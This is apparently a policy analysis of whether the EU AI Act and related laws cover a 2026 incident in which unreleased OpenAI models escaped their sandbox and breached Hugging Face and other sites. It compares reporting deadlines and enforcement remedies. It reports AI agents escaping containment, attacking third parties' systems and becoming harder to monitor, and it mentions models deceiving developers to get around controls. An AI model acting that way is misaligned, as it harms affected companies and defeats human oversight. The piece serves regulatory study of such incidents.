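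That answer is convincing for a model that the developer later releases, but less so for one that stays inside the company, because the Act defines a model's provider as someone who develops it and places it on the market. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) warns that although a developer may have duties while developing a model the Act covers, this does not establish that the Act covers every model a developer builds.

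### The rival readings

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, of the German think tank Centrum für Europäische Politik, concludes that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts the test because it was internal and the model was unreleased, and the duty to report under Article 55 applies only to models on the market. Küsters considers this gap structural, because developers have to run their most demanding tests before release. In aviation, by contrast, independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as ordinary ones.

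Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, also thinks the Act does not apply to testing. He told Euronews that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.

A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the AI Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

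This is a sensible policy, since an exemption meant for research should not protect a developer whose model attacks other companies. The legal argument is harder to make. The Commission can argue that breaking into Hugging Face was not "testing", so Article 2(8) no longer applied. But even without the exemption, to establish that OpenAI had a duty, the Commission still has to show that the model met the definition in Article 3(63) and that OpenAI was its provider.

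Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote before the 2026 incidents that the Act arguably does not apply while a company is only testing an unreleased model, but arguably does once the company puts the model to work internally. This is because "putting into service" includes supplying an AI system for the provider's "own use in the Union". Article 2(6) exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development.

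Pistillo's argument has two weak points. The rule on putting into service concerns AI systems, so applying it to the model inside a system takes a further step. The rule also requires use in the EU, and a developer could limit an internal model to its American staff. Under one of the Act's recitals, the duties for models also should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This would exempt a model that only helps plan office space but might not exempt one that writes the code for a public chatbot.

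Andrš agrees that companies cannot assume a model falls outside the Act because it stays in-house. This matters more as developers use AI to build its successors. If the successor will be a product, scientific research is hardly the sole purpose of that work, though a company might describe it that way. The period before release can also be long. According to Pistillo, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

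*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The difference may depend partly on which models are involved. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was bringing to market that summer, was also involved in the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). If OpenAI had already made it available in the EU, Article 55 applied to it regardless of the research model's status. A future breach might involve only unreleased models.

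Taken together, these arguments suggest that the answer depends on what the company was doing with the model.

| What the developer is doing | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Testing a model it already offers in the EU | Covered, because the exemption for testing ends when the model goes on the market |
| Testing a model before a planned release | Disputed; the Commission says duties begin with training, but it would not enforce them during tests unless the model escapes |
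| Using an unreleased model for its own work | Arguably covered, especially if staff in the EU use it or a product depends on it |
| Testing a model it never plans to release | Hardest to cover |
| Using a model only for scientific research | Probably exempt |

There may be a legal gap, but it does not let frontier models escape regulation altogether. The gap is widest for a model that a company only tests and never sells. If an incident involves both a released and an unreleased model, the AI Office can start with the released one.

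Even with a favourable ruling on coverage, the AI Office would still lack some of the remedies it needs. It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market, but this has no effect on a model that was never on that market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can also say it has shut the model down and is using a different one. The power to make a provider reduce a systemic risk is more useful, because the AI Office could apply it to the developer's test procedures.

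### Who must report, and how quickly

Article 55 requires a provider to report a serious incident "without undue delay", but sets no fixed deadline. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines. Other laws set their own. The last column in the table shows how each rule applies to the takeover of the German wiki, which was alarming but caused no measurable harm.

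| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Does the wiki takeover trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay | Unclear |
| Code of practice | Providers that signed it to the AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Perhaps the five-day deadline, if the takeover was a serious breach |
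| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to a market surveillance authority | Normally 15 days, less for a death or critical infrastructure | No |
| NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law | An affected organisation in a listed sector to its national authority | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours | Almost certainly not |
| GDPR | The organisation responsible for the personal data to its data protection authority | 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Only if it exposed personal data |
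| California's SB 53 | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer to a new state office | 72 hours | No, since it starts in January 2027 |

Article 73 does not apply yet because the high-risk duties have not begun, and even then it would not cover these agents unless they were part of a high-risk system. NIS2 protects services such as energy, transport and large digital providers, so a dormant wiki is very unlikely to qualify.

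Article 55 fits best, but the Act defines a "serious incident" by its actual consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A wiki full of machine-written messages seems to involve none of these. The agents' behaviour may be a warning of something worse, but the definition does not clearly cover warnings.

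California's law is similarly limited, because most of its categories of "critical safety incident" require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. One exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers have to decide whether an incident is grave enough to qualify.

OpenAI may not have been legally required to report even the Hugging Face breach. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says California's law did not require it, but LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, calls it "far from clear" whether the breach met the definitions in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Only California's was in force at the time. It requires developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury,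 according to the copy of the law on Counsel Stack.

California has one advantage over the EU, because SB 53 expressly covers models that companies use internally. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office doesn't have to wait for a release or an accident. But the developer writes the summary, so it will leave out any risk the developer has overlooked.

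The European deadlines are easier to apply to the Hugging Face incident, which was plainly a cybersecurity breach. OpenAI knew of its models' role by 21 July, so the code's five-day deadline would have ended by 26 July. OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, but the date of its report is not public.

These laws also split the evidence between authorities. In mid-July, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but not which model the system used. A victim can therefore report an attack early without being able to identify the developer. The developer can identify the model, but can report the attack only after noticing it. The two reports may also go to different authorities, such as the police and the AI Office. Unless someone passes on the victim's report, the AI Office may not hear of an attack until the developer reports it.

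### What OpenAI reported in Europe

Press reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report, but would not say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI did not report the case. Both outlets refer to the Commission's warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so they may be relying on the same statement, which one of them misunderstood. It is not known whether OpenAI told the AI Office about the wiki promptly.

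The RubyGems case is clearer. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That reading can be criticized, but the definition's focus on actual harm gives it some support.

Companies can report more than the law requires. OpenAI published an internal framework on 16 September for reporting misalignment, meaning cases where its models act in unintended ways, and disclosed further examples. This was useful, but it leaves the company to decide what to report. According to Bot Mutiny, the experts on the AI Act's Scientific Panel were concerned in October that many incidents might be going unreported.

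### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. Two days earlier, senior Commission officials had said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

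| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information to model providers |
| 12 October | The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, is reported as naming OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients |
| 14 October | Virkkunen says the AI Office has started enforcing the rules |
| November | News that the Commission has asked both companies for more details of the incidents |
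| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January |

In its first requests for information, the European Commission asked the developers of the most advanced models how they protect the models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that several Chinese companies also received binding requests.

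OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents about the incidents, but the Office considered them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By late November it had asked the companies how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked for information on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

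If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and fine the company if it ignores that one too. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, order a provider to take specific measures, and fine the provider for breaking the rules. As of early December, it had not announced any of these steps against OpenAI or Anthropic. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission was still assessing both companies' replies.

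Even if formal proceedings open in December, they will begin about five months after the breach. That is slower than the American export controls, which took Fable 5 offline within hours, but quicker than many European cases. The AI Office also had no enforcement powers for the first weeks after the breach. It sent its first requests about seven weeks before the FTC demanded documents.

### Staff and access

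The AI Office's unit for evaluating advanced models, which had 36 staff when its powers began, is supposed to cover four kinds of systemic risk: biological attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. On 18 May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups had warned the Commission that the Office's planned resources did not match its tasks, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

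The Office and its outside evaluators also struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The August powers should help, since the Commission can now require access to a model for an evaluation. But it also needs people who know how to test the model and who understand the developer's own test environment well enough to judge whether another escape is likely. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support this work. It has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models, according to Mätzler.

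The whistleblower channel could be particularly valuable for internal models. A user cannot complain about a model that only OpenAI's staff can see, and a national authority will not come across it during an inspection. An employee may be the only person outside management who knows about an incident before it affects another company.

More staff would help the AI Office check developers' answers and handle several cases at once, but it would not change the definition of a serious incident or settle whether the Act covers a research model. The Hugging Face case therefore involves both a shortage of staff and a possible gap in the law.

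### The case the Commission could bring

The Commission may be able to avoid part of the dispute over unreleased models. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could then focus on how each company assessed the risks of developing the models it sells, without having to prove that the escaped model was on the market.

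Some evidence supports such a case against OpenAI. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company saw warning signs weeks before the breach, and that it found in its own investigation that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind it. The Commission would still have to show that OpenAI should have recognised the risk at the time, and that the failure concerned a model the Act covers.

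Another difficulty is that the breach happened in July, before the Commission could enforce Article 55. OpenAI could argue that a fine would apply the new powers retroactively. The Commission could reply that the duties already existed and only the means of enforcing them were new. Its case would be stronger if it found failings that continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that OpenAI had not corrected.

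## Proposals for repairing shared enforcement

Governments have dealt with the same failures in other fields in four main ways. They can move the hardest cases to a central supervisor, make one agency responsible by default for cases that no other agency claims, set up a single place to submit reports, or pool technical experts.

| Remedy | How it works | Gap it mainly closes | Main cost | Who has proposed or adopted it for AI |
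|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central supervisor | One body decides, and national staff work in its teams | Capacity | Years of preparation and hundreds of staff | The Commission, in part, for AI that a model's developer builds itself |
| Default owner | A named authority must take a case if nobody else does | Waiting | Staff for cases outside the authority's field | Germany, in part |
| Shared front door | One report reaches every competent authority | Waiting, when authorities lack information | A secure system and common forms | Industry; the Commission proposed one that leaves out AI incidents |
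| Pooled expertise | Authorities share experts, investigations or laboratories | Capacity | Fees and equipment | The EU, in the AI Act |

A law that creates a central supervisor can also close a legal gap by giving that supervisor new powers, but the other three remedies mostly help authorities use the powers they already have.

### Banking supervision in the euro area

Until 2014, national authorities supervised the euro area's banks, including banks large enough to endanger several countries. Governments agreed during the debt crisis of 2012 to move the most important banks to the European Central Bank (ECB), which took over in November 2014. A bank normally moves to the ECB if it meets any of these tests:

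- It has more than €30 billion in assets.
- It is especially important to the economy of its country or the EU.
- It has more than €5 billion in assets and does a large share of its business in other participating countries.
- It has asked for or received money from the euro area's rescue funds.
- It is one of the three most significant banks in its country.

The ECB directly supervises a little over 110 banking groups, which hold more than 80% of the system's assets. National supervisors oversee about 2,000 smaller banks, but the ECB can take over the supervision of any of them if it considers this necessary for consistency.

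Each large bank has a joint supervisory team of ECB staff and supervisors from the countries where the bank operates. The team's coordinator works for the ECB and usually comes from a different country than the bank, and a new coordinator takes over every few years. The team therefore has people who know the bank's language and local law, but the bank's home authority does not control the case.

Some evidence suggests that this makes supervision stricter. Before the ECB took over, it and the national authorities examined 130 banks using a single method. They found that the banks had overvalued their assets by about €48 billion and that 25 were short of capital. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues found stronger evidence of local leniency in the United States. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same banks, and the federal ones lowered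 a bank's rating almost twice as often as the state ones.

Central supervision did less to solve the staff shortage. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2016 that national supervisors still led most on-site inspections and supplied most of the inspectors. In 2023 it found that the ECB had not raised capital requirements enough for some banks with riskier loans. The system is also expensive. Banks pay more than €600 million a year in supervisory fees.

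In November 2025 the Commission applied part of the banking model to AI by proposing a central role for the AI Office, as SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* describes. The final law, however, does not create joint teams. If it did, the Finnish inspectors who first heard from the call centre's employees could help investigate the developer instead of waiting for updates. Seconded staff would also help the AI Office's small unit for evaluating models.

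### The new anti-money-laundering authority

The EU is now building a second central supervisor, the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) in Frankfurt. One reason was a scandal at Danske Bank, whose Estonian branch handled about €200 billion in payments, many of them suspicious, between 2007 and 2015. Denmark supervised the bank and Estonia supervised the branch's compliance with local rules. In 2019, staff of the European Banking Authority proposed finding that both supervisors had broken EU law. The agency's board, made up mostly of national supervisors, rejected the proposal. The AI Board also consists of national representatives, so it might be similarly reluctant to criticise one of its members.

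From 2028, AMLA will directly supervise 40 financial institutions that present the biggest risk, according to Cyprus Mail's *Europe's anti-money laundering body set to be fully operational in 2028* (2026). Jones Day's *Direct Supervisory Powers of the New European Anti-Money Laundering Authority* (2025) explains that AMLA will choose them by looking first at how many countries a firm operates in and then at its risk. Only firms active in at least six EU countries normally qualify.

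| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Commission proposes the authority |
| End of 2025 | AMLA has met its target of hiring 120 of a planned 432 staff |
| August–September 2026 | National supervisors' deadline for collecting firms' data, followed by a provisional list of eligible firms |
| July–December 2027 | AMLA selects the firms |
| 1 January 2028 | Direct supervision begins |
| 31 December 2030 | Commission's deadline for evaluating AMLA |

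The 2026 dates come from A&O Shearman's *AMLA reporting package for selection of entities for direct supervision*, and the evaluation date from Arendt's *Regulation creating EU-wide AML/CFT authority known as AMLA*. AMLA will begin direct supervision about seven years after it was proposed. Frontier models change too quickly for governments to rely only on a new agency that takes that long to set up, although they could expand the AI Office sooner.

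FinTech Global's *AMLA finalises standards ahead of direct supervision era* reports that AMLA's standards cover how responsibility passes between national authorities and AMLA, and how they will work together afterwards. Article 75 of the AI Act has no rule for handing over open investigations, and copying AMLA's would take little effort.

If a national supervisor fails to act on AMLA's request to deal with serious breaches at a firm AMLA does not normally supervise, AMLA can also ask the Commission to let it take over supervision temporarily. A similar power would let the AI Office act when a national authority failed to deal with a dangerous high-risk system, without moving supervision of every high-risk system to the EU level.

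### Objections to centralising

Moving enforcement to a central body can lose knowledge that sector and national regulators have built up over many years. The AI Office would need specialists in medicine, lending and employment to replace the authorities that supervise AI in those fields. Joint teams reduce this problem, but they take experienced staff away from national authorities.

Centralising also creates a single point of failure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* illustrates the trade-off with American courts, where judges use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. States choose and restrict these tools independently, so one bad decision cannot affect every state. But no body monitors the tools across states, and the states do not share data on the tools' performance. Central monitoring with local enforcement would fix much of that without giving one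 agency control over every decision.

A central supervisor could also become too close to the companies it oversees, particularly when they are only a few large developers. The ECB's independence protects it from governments, and rotating its coordinators makes it harder for a bank to cultivate a friendly supervisor. The AI Office lacks the ECB's independence because it is part of the Commission.

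The EU's treaties limit the alternatives. They expressly allow governments to give the ECB supervisory tasks by unanimous agreement, but contain no similar provision for AI. In 1958, the Court of Justice held in *Meroni* (case 9/56) that EU institutions may not hand wide discretionary powers to outside bodies. It was more permissive in 2014, when Britain challenged the EU securities agency's power to ban short selling (C-270/12). The Court upheld the power because the law set precise conditions for using it and courts could review the agency's decisions.

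The EU could therefore probably create an independent AI agency, as it created AMLA, but would have to define the agency's powers narrowly. Narrow powers are easier to define for enforcing a documentation rule than for judging whether a new model is too dangerous. The AI Office avoids the *Meroni* limit because it is part of the Commission, which gives it broader discretion but less independence.

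### A default owner with a deadline

German disability law has one of the clearest rules for deciding which agency handles a case by default. Someone who needs help returning to work may have a claim against a health insurer, the pension insurer or the employment agency. The agency that receives the application has two weeks to decide whether it is responsible. If it does not pass the application on in time, it must handle the case itself, even if another agency should have paid.

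An agency that receives a forwarded application generally cannot send it back, and can pass it to a third agency only if that agency agrees. The agencies settle the costs among themselves later. The applicant does not have to wait while they argue, and an agency gains little by pretending that a case belongs to someone else.

The GDPR's three-week rule for local cases is a weaker version, since the authority that received the complaint keeps it if the lead authority declines. Germany's default to the Bundesnetzagentur settles who handles an unassigned AI case, but it helps less when two authorities can each plausibly think the other is responsible.

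The EU's Dublin rules on asylum, which a new law replaced in 2026, show that such a deadline can settle who is responsible for a case without ensuring that they act on it. If one country asked another to take over an applicant and got no answer within two months, the silence counted as agreement. But most agreed transfers never took place.

For AI complaints, a legislature could give each authority two weeks to accept a case or pass it on once. After that, a named market surveillance authority would have to investigate or give the complainant written reasons for refusing. That authority should have its own inspectors, which Ireland's AI office lacks. The rule would not conflict with the authorities' independence the way a coordinator's orders might, because the legislature would set it in advance and the authority handling the case would still decide it freely.

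The main drawback is the extra work. Other regulators might also send complicated cases to the default owner to avoid handling them. The German disability law discourages this by making the responsible agency pay in the end, and an AI law could do the same for the cost of technical tests.

Cross-border cases need a different rule. An unclaimed case should start with the authority that received the first well-supported complaint, and another authority should be able to take over if it has better access to the evidence. Giving every unclaimed case to the authority in the vendor's home country would bring back some of the GDPR's delays.

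### One front door for incident reports

The Commission's November 2025 digital package contained two proposals. One amended the AI Act and became law in July 2026. The other, still under negotiation, would amend data protection, privacy and cybersecurity rules and create a single entry point for incident reports.

Having to report one cyberattack several times is a common headache for companies, according to Slaughter and May's *EU proposes single-entry point for cyber incident reporting*. Under the Commission's proposal, they would report through one website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The site would cover five laws:

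- NIS2, on cybersecurity in important sectors
- the GDPR, on breaches of personal data
- DORA, on the digital resilience of financial firms
- eIDAS, on electronic identification and trust services
- the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, on essential services such as energy and transport

The AI Act is not on the list, as Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* points out. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked the EU to add the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers connected products.

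The plan would change how companies report incidents more than how authorities cooperate. In a presentation published by the Council, the Commission told governments that the plan would not change which authorities receive the reports or what those authorities can do. Authorities could use the site to share information about an incident, but only if their governments chose to use that feature.

France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden objected to the central site in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). They argued that national response teams collect forms and also help victims during an attack, and have spent years earning their trust. They warned that a database of weaknesses from across the EU would be a valuable target for attackers, and that a failure could disrupt reporting everywhere. They proposed an ENISA website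 that would only direct companies to the right national authority.

Another objection comes from CENTR, which represents Europe's national internet domain registries. It says the plan would mainly help a limited number of companies, normally based outside the EU, because EU companies typically report to one country even if they operate in many. Many frontier AI developers are based outside the EU, so this objection is weaker for AI incidents than for ordinary cyberattacks.

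The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Its version replaced the central site with one entry point in each country and an EU-level information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The Commission's version would not have begun operating until 18 months after the law took effect, or 24 if tests revealed problems. The Council's position also includes provisions on cross-border notifications, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Talks can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

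Neither version is a front door for people with complaints. The US Federal Trade Commission's Consumer Sentinel database comes closer. It collects fraud reports from several organisations and makes them available to law enforcement agencies around the country. This helps investigators spot patterns, but the FTC does not resolve individual complaints. A shared front door may worsen a waiting gap if many agencies can read a report and none has to respond, so it works best with a default owner.

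### Shared experts, investigations and laboratories

The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, for which the Commission sought 60 members. The panel advises the AI Office on general-purpose models and can send it a formal alert if it suspects a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. National authorities can also ask panel members for help, although their governments may have to pay fees. Paying these fees is cheaper than hiring a full team for a few difficult cases a year, but the authorities with the smallest budgets may hesitate to ask.

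The panel seems to have had little visible effect so far. Its members' concern about unreported incidents became public in October, but no formal alert about the 2026 break-ins is publicly known. The experts can question a developer's account of an escaped model, but to test it they depend on the AI Office for access to the model and the company's records.

Regulators have had little chance to test the Act's joint investigations because the high-risk duties have not begun. The GDPR has allowed joint operations since 2018, but authorities have rarely used them. Britain's ICO and Canada's privacy commissioner offer a more encouraging example from outside the EU. They jointly investigated a data breach at the genetic testing company 23andMe and published their findings in June 2025, about a year after announcing the investigation. They shared much of the work despite having different powers.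 The ICO fined the company £2.31 million, while the Canadian commissioner, who cannot impose fines, issued findings under Canadian law.

The EU also has shared technical facilities. The Commission's European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which opened in Seville in 2023, helps Commission staff examine platforms under the Digital Services Act. Four EU-funded networks let companies test AI for manufacturing, health care, farming and cities, but none specialises in hiring. The AI Act also requires the Commission to designate at least one testing support structure to help market surveillance authorities. Such a structure may have little work until those authorities begin checking high-risk systems.

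National sandboxes could provide some testing capacity, but they mainly serve companies preparing a product for sale. Ahern notes that sandboxes use a lot of resources and directly help only the companies they admit. Different national approaches could also lead to different readings of the AI Act and encourage companies to pick the most convenient sandbox. Ahern wants stronger EU coordination rather than one central sandbox. Coordination would keep local support while making the results more consistent.

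To keep the benefit of independent checks, authorities could share equipment and test data but let a second team repeat the most important tests.

### Two cases that need different remedies

The rejected job applicant and a model that escapes before release are both hard cases for the current system, but for nearly opposite reasons.

| Remedy | Rejected job applicant | Escaped, unreleased model |
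|---|---|---|
| Central supervisor | Little help, since a small vendor's hiring tool would probably stay with national authorities | More staff and expertise, but no certainty that the law covers the model |
| Default owner | One authority must investigate or explain its refusal | Little help in Europe, where the AI Office is already the only AI Act authority for models |
| Shared front door | Her complaint could reach the equality, data protection and AI authorities together | The victim's and developer's reports could reach the AI Office together, if it covered AI incidents |
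| Pooled expertise | Engineers could test the tool with pairs of CVs | Experts could check the developer's containment, if they had access |

Several authorities can examine parts of the applicant's complaint, but she needs one of them to take charge of it and obtain evidence. It would help her most if one authority were responsible for the complaint by default and had access to a shared laboratory. A common complaint form could also state the six-month limit for a discrimination claim and be used to route the claim to the right tribunal, as long as the law counted the form as a valid filing.

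In the case of the escaped model, it is clear which AI Act authority should act, but not whether that authority has the power to do so. A front door for reports could have connected Hugging Face's early report with what OpenAI later learned about its own models. But it would not have made OpenAI notice the attack sooner or required the company to report a near miss. The EU would have to amend the AI Act to clearly cover unreleased models and to count dangerous escapes as serious incidents even when they cause no measurable harm.
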